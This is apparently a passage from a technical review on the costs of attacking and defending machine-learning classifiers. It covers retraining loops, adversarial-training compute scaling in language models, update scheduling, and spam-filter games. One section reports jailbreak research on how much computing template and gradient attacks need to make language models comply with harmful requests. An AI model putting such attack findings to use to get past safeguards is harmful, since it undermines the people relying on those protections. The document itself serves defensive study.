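Standard adversarial training creates new attacks for every batch and then discards them. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, keep them instead, in a loop that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, find the attacker's best alteration against this model.
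3. Add the successful alterations to the training set, labelled as malicious, unless they are already there.
4. Retrain on the larger set and go back to the second step. Stop when no new alterations appear.

The attacker, like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, leaves a message alone if no disguise is worth its cost. So the loop can end because the training set already contains every attack or because the remaining attacks aren't worth their cost. In the experiments, it usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds.

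Stopping there gives the learner a guarantee. Let $L_A(\theta)$ be the loss on the original data when the attacker responds to model $\theta$, let $L_R(\theta)$ be the loss on the enlarged training set, and let $\hat\theta$ be the final model. Then

$$\min_\theta L_A(\theta)\;\le\;L_A(\hat\theta)\;\le\;L_R(\hat\theta)$$

The inequality on the right holds because the enlarged set contains the best attack on the final model, and the other added examples can only increase the total loss. If the final training loss is low, the attacker can do little harm on these data.

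The bound can be loose. Suppose a spam message has a loss of 0.1 in its original form, and the loop has added three disguised versions with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the third is the best attack on the final model, the message contributes 0.4 to the loss under attack but 0.8 to the bound.

The guarantee also requires the learner to find the attacker's best alteration, which is often computationally intractable. Li and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which holds with high probability, for an approximate search that starts from many random points. The guarantee does not hold if the learner removes or reweights the added examples, even to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that it also does not hold if the learner mixes attack generation with gradient steps, as standard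 adversarial training does.

Each round can add one new example for every original malicious example. With 10,000 messages, 2,000 of them spam, the model trains on up to 12,000 messages in the second round and 28,000 in the tenth. Over ten rounds, it processes up to 190,000 messages, 19 times as many as if it trained once, not counting the search for attacks. The learner can reduce this by grouping similar spam messages or by training only on the newly added examples.

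This is still far less work than solving the game exactly. An exact method by Li and Vorobeychik could handle only 10 to 30 features, while the loop handled thousands. On Enron emails described by 30 features, the loop did nearly as well as the exact method. The loop also had little effect on accuracy when nobody attacked.

Simulated attacks need no new labels and can replace some of the updates that a learner would otherwise make after real attacks. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated relearning a weak solution because attackers adapt quickly and each update requires many new labels. Paying crowd workers for labels also gives attackers a chance to corrupt the labels.

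### Model size and the cost of defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how these costs change as language models grow. They used two families of openly available models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks:

- recognising spam;
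- judging whether a film review is positive;
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant;
- choosing the more harmless of two such conversations;
- checking whether two passwords match;
- finding the longer of two words.

Adversarial training used Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and covered only the classifiers, not the seventh task, which tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

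The attacks add a short string of text to the input, and the stronger ones search for a string that causes an error. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, drawn partly from this pool and partly from clean data. They made the attack stronger each round because the model soon learned to resist an attack of fixed strength. They estimated compute by recording every forward and backward pass and converting these to operations with the approximation above. The total includes both the search for attacks and the training itself.

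On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation in total because each pass through a larger model requires more. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas it fell in most of the experiments on images and tabular data, so adversarial training does not always lower $V$ in this way.

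Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on this growth by reanalysing the public data from these experiments, with an analysis plan registered in advance. The main analysis covers spam filters of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It asks how much computing each needs before a strong attack succeeds at most 10% of the time, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. The answer grows as

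$$N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 38% as many examples but four times as much computing. Pretraining, the initial training on general text, grows in proportion to $N$ for these models, so the defence takes a shrinking share of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

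Estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though one was too uncertain to classify. The exponents may be too low because Howe and colleagues changed their recipe with model size. Small models trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest trained for 5, which may have inflated the compute used for small models. Among the four smallest spam filters, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the recipe changes lowered the exponents.

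Canale also found that using adversarial examples that take little compute to generate can fail to save compute overall. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random strings, the stronger attack's success rate never fell below 15% on any of the four tasks, so no model met the 10% target.

### When attackers spend more too

Howe and colleagues also asked how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs. This amount, $A$, rises with the computing $D$ that the learner spends on adversarial training, roughly as

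$$A\propto D^{s}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $s$, and $s$ was below 1 for every model size studied. If $s=0.5$, for example, doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^{0.5}\approx1.41$. The attacker then needs 41% more resources to keep the same success rate, and an attacker who doubles their resources succeeds more often than before. At this slope, the learner would have to use a hundred times the resources to make the attack require ten times as much.

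A defence can still be a good investment when the slope is below 1, because the learner trains once while the attacker pays for every input. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who spends 10 cents per input pays an average of $5 per success. Doubling the defence in this example raises that to $7.07, which deters any attacker whose gain per success is between $5 and $7.07, however many inputs the attacker planned to send.

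The slope describes a model of fixed size, but a learner can also choose a larger model. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually need less computing than attack if the trend continues. Canale's estimate shows how this could happen. Against a model ten times as large, an attack with a fixed number of steps takes about ten times as much computing, but the training that keeps the attack's success rate at 10% takes only four times as much. Across model sizes, attack computing therefore grows as defence computing to the power $1/0.60\approx1.7$, a slope above 1. Canale's interval gives a range of 1.3 to 2.4 for this slope.

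A larger model gives the learner this advantage but costs more to pretrain and to run on every input, including legitimate ones. Howe and colleagues add that more capable models are more desirable targets, so the attacker's gain may rise along with the attack cost.

The advantage also depends on the attacker using a search that takes a lot of computing. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing attackers needed to make language models comply with half of a set of harmful requests. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, that amount rose 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's gradients, but only 2.8-fold for one that rewords requests with ready-made templates. Against the larger model, the template attack needed about a seventeenth as much computing as the gradient attack and succeeded more often within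 ten attempts (94% compared with 73%). A sensible attacker would choose the template attack, against which the larger model offers little extra protection.

Computing was also cheap in absolute terms. The gradient-based attack took Ehghaghi and colleagues 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about 1 to 3 minutes per request. At $1 an hour, each request would cost 1.5 to 5 cents. The cheaper attacks would cost half a cent or less per request. Even a tenfold increase in these prices would deter only attackers with small gains, unless attackers also had to pay for expertise or risked a penalty.

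An update made for another purpose can reduce the computation an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested versions of one model from successive stages of its training. To reach a 50% success rate, the template attack needed 52 trillion operations against an early version trained on example answers and 26 trillion against the final version. A learner who tests only the model's usefulness before release would miss this increase in vulnerability.

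### When to update the model

Each update has a price, so the learner shouldn't update whenever a newer model would be slightly better. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh this price against the errors of an ageing model. Besides computing and energy, they count the staff who deploy and maintain the model, the collection and cleaning of data, and the risk that comes with any new release. If the model judges $n$ inputs per period and each error costs $e$, the total cost over $T$ periods is

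$$e\,n\Big(\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{error rate}_t\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{C_1}{e\,n}$$

where $R$ is the number of updates and $C_1$ the cost of each. Suppose that a filter judges a million messages a week, an error costs 1 cent and an update costs $1,000. Then $\alpha=0.1$. An update that lowers the error rate by two percentage points saves $200 a week and pays for itself after five weeks.

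Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many updates can be worthwhile. If using data from one period later changes the error rate by at most $\ell$, the best schedule has no more than

$$T-\sqrt{\alpha/\ell}$$

updates. With ten periods and $\ell=0.01$, the limit is six updates if $\alpha=0.1$ and none if $\alpha=0.9$.

One method forecasts the errors of current and future models from the records of a few earlier ones, and updates the model only if a cautious estimate of the total cost favours it. It achieved the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On a dataset of electricity prices, it averaged 2.5 updates when the cost of an update was low ($\alpha=0.1$) and 0.1 when it was high ($\alpha=0.9$). A standard method that updates whenever the data shift averaged one update in both cases, and its total cost was 10% higher at $\alpha=0.1$ and 22% higher at $\alpha=0.9$. With perfect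 knowledge of future errors, the best schedule at $\alpha=0.1$ averaged 5.6 updates, so the forecasts could still be improved.

Regol and colleagues assume that the data drift regardless of what the learner does, but spammers react to the filter. If they need only three weeks to get around the update in the example above, the update saves $600 and costs $1,000. Waiting can also cost more than forecast, because spammers who find a weakness may send more mail to exploit it. One of the seven datasets contains fake reviews, but the method treats changes in them as drift. A learner who faces attackers would have to forecast how long each update delays them.

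### Adapting without starting again

The learner can also reduce the time and resources each update takes. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge a defence partly by how quickly it recovers from a new kind of attack. Their definition sets a limit on errors under known attacks, a higher limit for new attacks, and a deadline for bringing errors under a new attack within the lower limit. They note that in an earlier comparison across many kinds of attack, the best defence had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% against the worst attack.

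Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a model on CIFAR-10 against one kind of attack and then introduced three others, which distorted shapes, changed each pixel by a limited amount, or shifted colours. After introducing each new attack, they trained the existing model for 10 more passes through the data, compared with 100 for the original training.

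Training only on the newest attack made the model forget earlier ones. After an update for distorted shapes, accuracy against the original attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Adding a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's outputs kept it at 62.2%. The best overall version combined this penalty with continued practice against the old attacks:

| Training method | Hours | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of four attacks |
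|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 61.1 | 84.3% | 37.4% |
| From scratch, average over all attacks | 51.6 | 87.8% | 30.4% |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 13.2 | 86.3% | 30.8% |
| First model and three updates | 26.9 | 87.6% | 34.9% |

The first model took 17.2 of the 26.9 hours, about twice as long as training it without the penalty. Each later update took 2.9 to 3.5 hours. A learner who knew all four attacks at the start could train from scratch on randomly chosen ones in half the total time, though with less robustness. The short updates are more valuable when attacks arrive one at a time. If a new attack causes $100 of harm per hour until the learner responds, updating in 3.4 hours instead of 13.2 avoids about $980 of harm.

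These hours cover only computing. The learner must also discover the attack, learn enough about it to simulate it, and test the new model before release, which may take longer than the training. Dai and colleagues found the robustness advantage over training from scratch only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and a small selection of ImageNet classes, they got better results by training from scratch.

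## A game with all three terms worked through

The cost of updating a model also affects attackers, because they gain less from a disguise if the learner will soon respond to it. Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning*, study this in a game between a spammer and the operator of a spam filter. The payoffs include the spammer's gain, the attack cost and the operator's cost of updating the filter. The spammer moves first, and the operator sees the attack before responding.

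### Deterrence by retraining

In the simplest version, the spammer either attacks by disguising the spam or leaves it as it is, and the learner then either retrains the filter or keeps it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the undisguised spam that gets through earns the spammer 2 and harms the learner by 2. A disguise costs the spammer 3 and raises both the gain and the harm to 10. Retraining costs the learner 4 and brings both back to 2.

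| Spammer's move | Learner's reply | Spammer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | Keep the filter | 2 | −2 |
| No attack | Retrain | 2 | −6 |
| Attack | Keep the filter | 7 | −10 |
| Attack | Retrain | −1 | −6 |

Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first. After an attack, the learner retrains, because its payoff is −6 if it retrains and −10 if it keeps the filter. Without an attack, it keeps the filter, for a payoff of −2 instead of −6. The spammer therefore gets −1 from attacking and 2 from not attacking, so it leaves the spam unchanged.

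Now suppose that retraining costs 9. After an attack, the learner would get −11 by retraining and −10 by keeping the filter, so it keeps the filter. The spammer attacks and earns 7. Deterrence fails once retraining costs more than the 8 units of harm it would prevent.

The learner doesn't retrain in either case, but the higher retraining cost raises its loss from 2 to 10. The learner should therefore be willing to spend up to 8 in advance on anything that lowers the retraining cost enough to deter the attack, such as an automated way to label new spam.

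The learner could also threaten to retrain at a loss. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, note that a game of this kind can let the learner punish an attacker at the learner's own expense. If the spammer believed the threat, the learner would never have to carry it out. But once an attack has happened, retraining costs 9 and prevents only 8 of harm, so the spammer has reason to doubt the threat unless the learner has made a binding commitment to retrain.

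Retraining must also be fast to deter the spammer. If the old filter stays in use for 40% of the period after an attack, the disguise brings in an extra 3.2 before it stops working. The spammer then earns 2.2 by attacking, compared with 2 by not attacking. With a retraining cost of 4, the learner still retrains, but the spammer attacks anyway.

### The continuous game

In Liu and Chawla's continuous version, both players choose how far to move. Each message has a score for how legitimate it looks. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 for spam and 10 for legitimate mail, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. The filter blocks every message that scores below a boundary, which starts halfway between the means at 5.5.

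The spammer shifts the spam distribution by $u$ towards the legitimate mail, and the learner then moves the boundary to $w$. The shares of spam missed and of legitimate mail blocked are

$$M(u,w)=1-\Phi\Big(\frac{w-1-u}{2}\Big),\qquad B(w)=\Phi\Big(\frac{w-10}{2}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The spammer's payoff is the missed-spam rate minus $\alpha$ times a divergence, a measure of how much the shifted distribution differs from the original:

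$$U_A=M(u,w)-\alpha\,\frac{u^2}{4}$$

The learner pays $\beta$ times the square of the boundary's move. The published results fit the payoff

$$U_L=2-2\big[M(u,w)+B(w)\big]-\beta\,(w-5.5)^2$$

which adds the two rates of correct verdicts and subtracts the two error rates. In practice, an update can cost much the same however far the boundary moves, but the squared penalty makes the learner's reply easy to analyse.

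The paper's printed formula for the spammer's penalty needs a correction. It gives $u^2/4$, but the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is $u^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is $u^2/8$ here. The results below use the printed formula. With the usual divergence, the same attacks would occur at twice the value of $\alpha$.

### Free updates

If $\beta=0$, the learner's best boundary is always halfway between the two means, at $w=5.5+u/2$. For every unit that the spam moves, the boundary follows by half a unit, which leaves the spammer with the other half. Substituting this reply into the spammer's payoff gives

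$$U_A=1-\Phi\Big(\frac{9-u}{4}\Big)-\alpha\,\frac{u^2}{4}$$

An additional unit of shift raises the missed-spam rate by $\varphi\big((9-u)/4\big)/4$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and raises the penalty by $\alpha u/2$. At the spammer's best shift, these are equal:

$$\varphi\Big(\frac{9-u}{4}\Big)=2\alpha u$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, the solution is $u=0.394$. The left side is then $\varphi(2.15)\approx0.039$, and the right side is $2\times0.05\times0.394\approx0.039$. The filter misses 1.57% of the spam, compared with 1.22% if the spammer does nothing.

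If $\alpha=0$, the attack cost is zero and the spammer shifts by the full 9 units. Spam and legitimate mail then have the same distribution, so wherever the learner puts the boundary, the share of spam missed and the share of legitimate mail blocked add up to 100%.

Between these cases, the attack grows abruptly as $\alpha$ falls, because the condition can have more than one solution and the spammer chooses the one with the highest payoff. When $\alpha$ drops from just above 0.024 to just below it, the best shift jumps from about 1.3 to about 8.1, and the share of spam that the filter misses rises from 2.7% to 41%.

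The published table's row for $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0$ is misleading because the result listed there satisfies the condition for $\alpha=0.03$ instead. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the spammer's payoff keeps rising until the two distributions coincide.

### Costly updates

With $\alpha$ still at 0.05, comparing $\beta=0$ with $\beta=0.1$ shows how the update cost changes the attack. Liu and Chawla published the shifts and missed-spam rates for both cases, and the other entries follow from the formulas.

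| | No attack | Free updates ($\beta=0$) | Costly updates ($\beta=0.1$) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shift of the spam | 0 | 0.394 | 1.652 |
| Boundary | 5.50 | 5.70 | 5.83 |
| Spam missed | 1.22% | 1.57% | 5.58% |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 1.22% | 1.57% | 1.86% |
| Spammer's payoff | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

The spammer's own cost is the same in both games, but the shift is four times as large when updates are costly because the learner moves the boundary less in response to each additional unit of shift. Near the second solution, the boundary moves only about 0.27 units per additional unit, so the spammer keeps 0.73 instead of 0.5. This larger gain per unit makes it worthwhile for the spammer to shift further.

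The larger attack raises the share of spam the learner misses from 1.57% to 3.3%, which is what it would miss even if it could answer the shift of 1.652 with a free update. Leaving the boundary too low raises the share further, to 5.58%. A learner that weighed the update cost only against the present attack would count only the second increase.

The published shift is also only a local optimum, and the spammer can do better with a much larger one. A shift of about 7.5 costs the spammer 0.70 and gets about 87% of the spam through, for a payoff of 0.17 instead of 0.02. The learner replies by moving the boundary only to about 6.2, because moving it far enough to catch most of this spam would have a high training cost and block much more legitimate mail. If updates were free, the learner would move the boundary to 9.25 and miss 35% of the spam, and the attack would cost the spammer more than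 it gained. The conclusion that costly updates lead to larger attacks still holds, but the published figures greatly understate how much larger these attacks can be.

### The test on real email

Liu and Chawla also applied the game to 15 months of real email, using a local search to look for the players' best moves. Exact solutions are rarely practical when one optimisation is nested inside another, because such problems are NP-hard even if everything in them is linear (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011, *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*). But a local search can stop at the nearest peak, which is a serious weakness in a game where a distant peak may be several times higher.

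Mail collected over more than a year is a better test than a single batch because it includes changes that real spammers made. However, the messages show which words the spammers used, not what the changes cost them or what an update would have cost the provider. The spammers also weren't responding to Liu and Chawla's filter. The test can therefore show how a filter trained this way handles later mail, but not whether the prospect of retraining would have deterred anyone.

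### Who moves first

Brückner and Scheffer object to Liu and Chawla's order of play, in which the attacker moves first. They argue that this reveals how future data will differ before the learner chooses a model, so the learner has the easy task of fitting a model to the altered data. They find this contrary to the idea of an adversarial problem and have the learner move first. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* also has the learner move first, on the grounds that a learner is likely to publish its classifier. The attacker-first version is still in use, and *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) calls it a common framework for adversarial training.

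Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how often each player adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can study it and tailor their mail to it, so the learner leads. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their mail once a week, the filter adapts to a new disguise soon after it appears, and the disguise faces that adapted filter for most of the week. A sensible spammer therefore chooses the disguise that will do best after the filter has adapted, which makes the spammer the leader. They prove that the players' learning brings them to the corresponding equilibrium in each case, provided that one player adapts much faster than the other and some technical conditions hold.

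Moving second is never worse for a player in a zero-sum game, because the second player can respond to the first player's move. In other games, a player may do better moving first or second. Zrnic and colleagues found that both players can even prefer that the learner move second.

In one of their examples, a learner predicts an outcome by linear regression, and the people it judges can shift their features by a limited distance to raise their predicted scores. Suppose the true weight of the relevant feature is 1 and the limit is 2. If the learner leads, people will shift by the full 2, so it lowers the weight to 0.2. They gain $2\times0.2=0.4$, and the learner's loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is 0.4. If the people lead, the learner sees their shift before it sets the weight. They shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the learner lower the weight enough to reduce their gain.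 The learner sets the weight at 0.5, the people gain 0.5, and the learner's loss falls to 0.25.

The same happens in Liu and Chawla's game with $\alpha=0.05$ and free updates. If the learner has to commit first and leaves the boundary at 5.5, the spammer shifts by about 6 and gets 77% of the spam through. To make such attacks unprofitable, the learner has to raise the boundary to about 7.44, where it misses almost no spam but blocks 10% of legitimate mail. When the spammer moves first, the learner misses only 1.57% of spam and blocks only 1.57% of legitimate mail. The spammer also does better by moving first, with a payoff of 0.014 instead of about 0.001.

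High training costs can reverse the learner's preference between committing and following. With $\beta=0.1$, committing to the boundary of 7.44 gives it a payoff of about 1.42. Following gives it 1.84 if the spammer stops at the published shift of 1.652, but only about 0.14 if the spammer finds the shift of 7.5. A learner whose training costs keep it from reacting fully may therefore do better with a strict filter chosen in advance. The equivalence with a zero-sum game does not apply here, because the players do not move simultaneously.

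Brückner and Scheffer's objection is strongest for a learner that updates rarely. A learner that retrains often can see the attacker's move before making its next one. But it also incurs the update cost many times, and Zrnic and colleagues assume that the learner can choose its pace freely.

### Choosing the features before the game

Kantarcioglu and Xi also let the attacker move first, because they consider this order common in real applications. The attacker alters the objects they control, and the learner then observes the change and sets a defensive rule. The attacker earns a profit from each undetected object, minus a penalty for altering it. The game penalizes the learner for errors but not for updating its rule.

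In their view, the learner still has an advantage because it chooses its features and learning algorithm before the attacker moves. If the equilibrium is unsatisfactory, the learner can change those choices or make some features more expensive to alter.

The example has three features, each of which the learner could use alone. Attacks and legitimate objects are equally common, and both have a standard deviation of 1 on every feature. An undetected attack earns the attacker at most 1, less a penalty for each unit of alteration. If the attacker alters nothing, the error rates follow from the distance between the two classes' means.

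| Feature | Legitimate mean | Attack mean | Penalty per unit | Error rate without an attack | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Second | 1 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The second feature is the best choice, even though the third separates the classes best before an attack and the first has the highest attack cost. A learner who picked features by their accuracy on old data would choose the third, which is the worst of the three.

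Free alterations make the classes identical in Liu and Chawla's game at $\alpha=0$, but not on the third feature here, because Kantarcioglu and Xi's attacker can only multiply the feature by a constant. Multiplying by a quarter gives the attacks the same mean as legitimate objects but makes their values much less spread out, and the learner can use that difference.

Kantarcioglu and Xi find equilibria with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse move to escape a local maximum. For each candidate attack, they retrain the classifier and use simulated objects to estimate the attacker's average profit. The search may find several equilibria that are equally good for the attacker but not for the learner, so they recommend repeating the search and examining the learner's best and worst results.

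### Versions with neural networks

Chivukula, Liu and colleagues carried the attacker-first game over to convolutional neural networks, a standard kind of image classifier. An early version, *Adversarial learning games with deep learning models*, used handwritten digits. In a later one, Chivukula and Liu (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries*, had the attacker add a pattern $\delta$ to the images of one digit so that the network would mistake it for another. The attacker's payoff is

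$$U_A=1+\lambda\,e-\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $e$ is the share of the targeted digit's images that the network fails to recognise, $\lambda$ is the weight on this error, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the pattern. The gain and attack cost remain, but the learner's update cost is gone. The game is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same number, and the network retrains after every attack without paying for it. The attacker searches for better patterns by simulated annealing or a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly changes the best candidates so far. The game ends when the attacker's payoff stops rising.

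The original network distinguished 2 from 8 with an F-measure of 0.870. Attacks from a genetic algorithm reduced this to 0.702, and retraining on the altered images raised it to 0.909. Chivukula and Liu also trained a network against five attackers at once and again found that retraining restored its performance. But they added the same final patterns to the retraining images and the test images. The experiment therefore shows that the network can learn to handle attacks it has seen, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who responds to the retrained network.

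Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, brought the learner's cost back, at least in the definition of the game. They write the sum of the payoffs as

$$U_A+U_L=K+\lambda\,C_A+C_L(w)$$

where $K$ is a constant, $C_A$ is the attack cost, $\lambda$ is now the weight on that cost, and $C_L(w)$ is the cost of retraining the network to weights $w$. The retraining cost can depend on running time, the amount of training data and the number of attackers. The signs are puzzling, because the equation as printed raises the total payoff when either cost rises. If the costs are positive numbers, a learner who followed it literally would be rewarded for expensive retraining.

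This has little effect on the experiments, which do not use the retraining cost. Chivukula and colleagues explain that the retraining cost usually has no formula to optimise, and they track only the attack cost to decide when the game has ended. Their attacker maximises the network's error minus a penalty for the size of the alteration. The attacker changes a compressed description of the images rather than the pixels directly, and a second network turns that description back into images.

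Error here is 100 minus the F-measure, in percent. On seven pairs of digits, the attacks raised error from 1–5% to 9–55%, and retraining lowered it to 4–6%. On the faces of eight public figures, retraining lowered it from 28–44% to 10–27%. The retrained network was again tested on the kind of alterations it had been trained on.

In both papers, the network retrains after each attack, whatever the training cost. The attacker therefore never faces a learner that would tolerate some errors to avoid that cost. In Liu and Chawla's game, the larger attack was profitable because the learner would do so.

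## When attacking pays and when defending pays

Researchers testing new defences usually assume that defending is worthwhile, and measure accuracy with either every input attacked or none. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) ask when a learner should use a robust model if attackers control only some of the inputs and attack only when doing so gives them a net gain.

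In their game, the learner chooses among several models and the attacker simultaneously chooses among several attacks, including no attack. They solve the smallest version, where the learner chooses between a standard model and a robust one, and the attacker either uses a single available attack or doesn't attack.

### The attacker's break-even rate

With a gain of $G$, a failure penalty of $F$ and an attack cost of $C_A$, the attacker's average payoff per attempt is again

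$$U_A=p\,G-(1-p)\,F-C_A=p\,(G+F)-F-C_A$$

The paper's own simplified version has a minus sign before the term with the success rate, which would make attackers worse off the more often they succeeded. Its later results use the correct sign. Setting the payoff to zero gives the break-even success rate:

$$p^*=\frac{C_A+F}{G+F}$$

With a cost of 0.02, a penalty of 0.50 and a reward of 5, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of $0.52/5.50$, or about 9.5%. At a success rate of 20%, the attacker earns an average of 0.58 per attempt. At 5%, the attacker loses about 0.25. The total payoff is proportional to the number of attempts, so the attacker alters either every input under their control or none. Fixed costs don't affect the decision, because Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker incurs them even without attacking.

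In this example, the penalty matters much more than the cost per attempt. Doubling the cost to 0.04 raises the break-even rate only to 9.8%, while doubling the penalty to 1 raises it to 17%. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same condition without a penalty. Without the penalty, a defence would have to block 99.6% of attempts to make this attack unprofitable, compared with 90.5% when the penalty is 0.50.

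The formula compares attacking with doing nothing, but a fraudster may intend to submit the payment anyway and only be deciding whether to disguise it. The penalty then applies to any failed attempt, disguised or not. If the undisguised payment succeeds with probability $p_0$, the disguise is worthwhile when

$$(p-p_0)(G+F)>C_A$$

With the same figures, a disguise has to raise the success rate by only 0.36 percentage points to be worthwhile. A penalty can therefore discourage fraud, but it gives people who still attempt fraud more reason to use a disguise.

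### The learner's threshold

The learner earns $v$ for each correct output, loses $h$ for each error and pays $c$ to run the model on each input. If the attacker alters a share $\rho$ of the inputs, a model with clean accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $b$ is correct on a share

$$q=(1-\rho)\,a+\rho\,b$$

of all inputs, and the learner's average payoff per input is

$$vq-h(1-q)-c=Rq-h-c,\qquad R=v+h$$

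Here $R$ is the difference in value between a correct output and an error on each input. Training costs don't appear because Samsinger and colleagues assume they are the same for both models.

Switching from the standard model to the robust one loses clean accuracy $\Delta_a$ on the unaltered inputs and gains robust accuracy $\Delta_b$ on the altered ones. If both models cost the same to run, the switch pays when $\rho\,\Delta_b>(1-\rho)\,\Delta_a$, or

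$$\rho>\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_a+\Delta_b}$$

Suppose that the standard model has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 10%, and the robust model has 90% and 55%. By switching to the robust model, the learner loses 0.05 in accuracy on clean inputs and gains 0.45 on attacked ones, so the threshold is $0.05/(0.05+0.45)=10\%$. If the attacker controls a smaller share of inputs than this, the standard model is the better choice even if the attacker alters all of them. Goodfellow's figure of 7.1% for ImageNet is the same kind of threshold.

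A robust model that costs more to run has a higher threshold. Some defences, for example, classify many randomly altered copies of each input. If one pass costs 0.01 cents, a defence that uses 100 passes costs about 1 cent more per input. With 10 cents at stake, this adds 0.1 to the numerator and raises the threshold from 10% to about 30%. Adversarial training doesn't change the model's size, so it usually doesn't add to the running cost.

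### Thresholds for image models

Samsinger and colleagues applied the rule to published results on CIFAR-10. The threshold was about 17% for the larger of Mądry and colleagues' networks, whose clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and about 10% for models trained with the FreeAT shortcut.

The FreeAT results also show that the best strength of defence depends on how common attacks are. FreeAT trains on each batch several times in a row, and its inventors recommended eight repetitions. Samsinger and colleagues found that eight repetitions were best only if the attacker altered more than about 30% of the inputs. Between 10% and 30%, two repetitions were better. Four or ten repetitions were never best.

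These thresholds are now mainly of historical interest because robust models have improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image models with a standard suite of attacks, lists a robust version of the common WideResNet-28-10 architecture with a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73%, compared with 94.78% and 0% for the standard version. For this pair, the threshold is $2.62/(2.62+67.73)$, or 3.7%.

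The result depends on which standard model the learner would otherwise use. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 robust models with standard ones and argues that papers on robustness rarely show this baseline. For the same architecture, Bunzel uses a clean accuracy of 96.0%, and the best standard model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%. If these models also have no robust accuracy, the thresholds for the robust WideResNet-28-10 are:

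| Standard model | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same architecture, RobustBench's figure | 94.78% | 2.62 points | 3.7% |
| Same architecture, Bunzel's figure | 96.0% | 3.84 points | 5.4% |
| Best standard model | 99.5% | 7.34 points | 9.8% |

A learner who wants the best available classifier should use the last row. The other rows come closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, although the robust model also trained on 20 million synthetic images. Comparing models of different sizes can be misleading. The leaderboard's top model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its threshold against the standard WideResNet-28-10 would be only 1.5%, but the leaderboard model is a much larger network.

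Typical robust models do worse than the best ones, especially on harder tasks. Bunzel's averages for robust models and standard models of the same or similar architecture imply thresholds of about 12% on CIFAR-10, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100. These figures again assume that the standard models have no robust accuracy.

In one illustration, Samsinger and colleagues let the attacker control 45% of the inputs, but they call this very high and think the real share could be as low as 1%. At 1%, the standard model is the better choice even with a threshold of 3.7%. Their advice for learners who face few attacks therefore still applies despite better robust models, as long as the game-theoretic model's other assumptions hold.

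### When both players randomise

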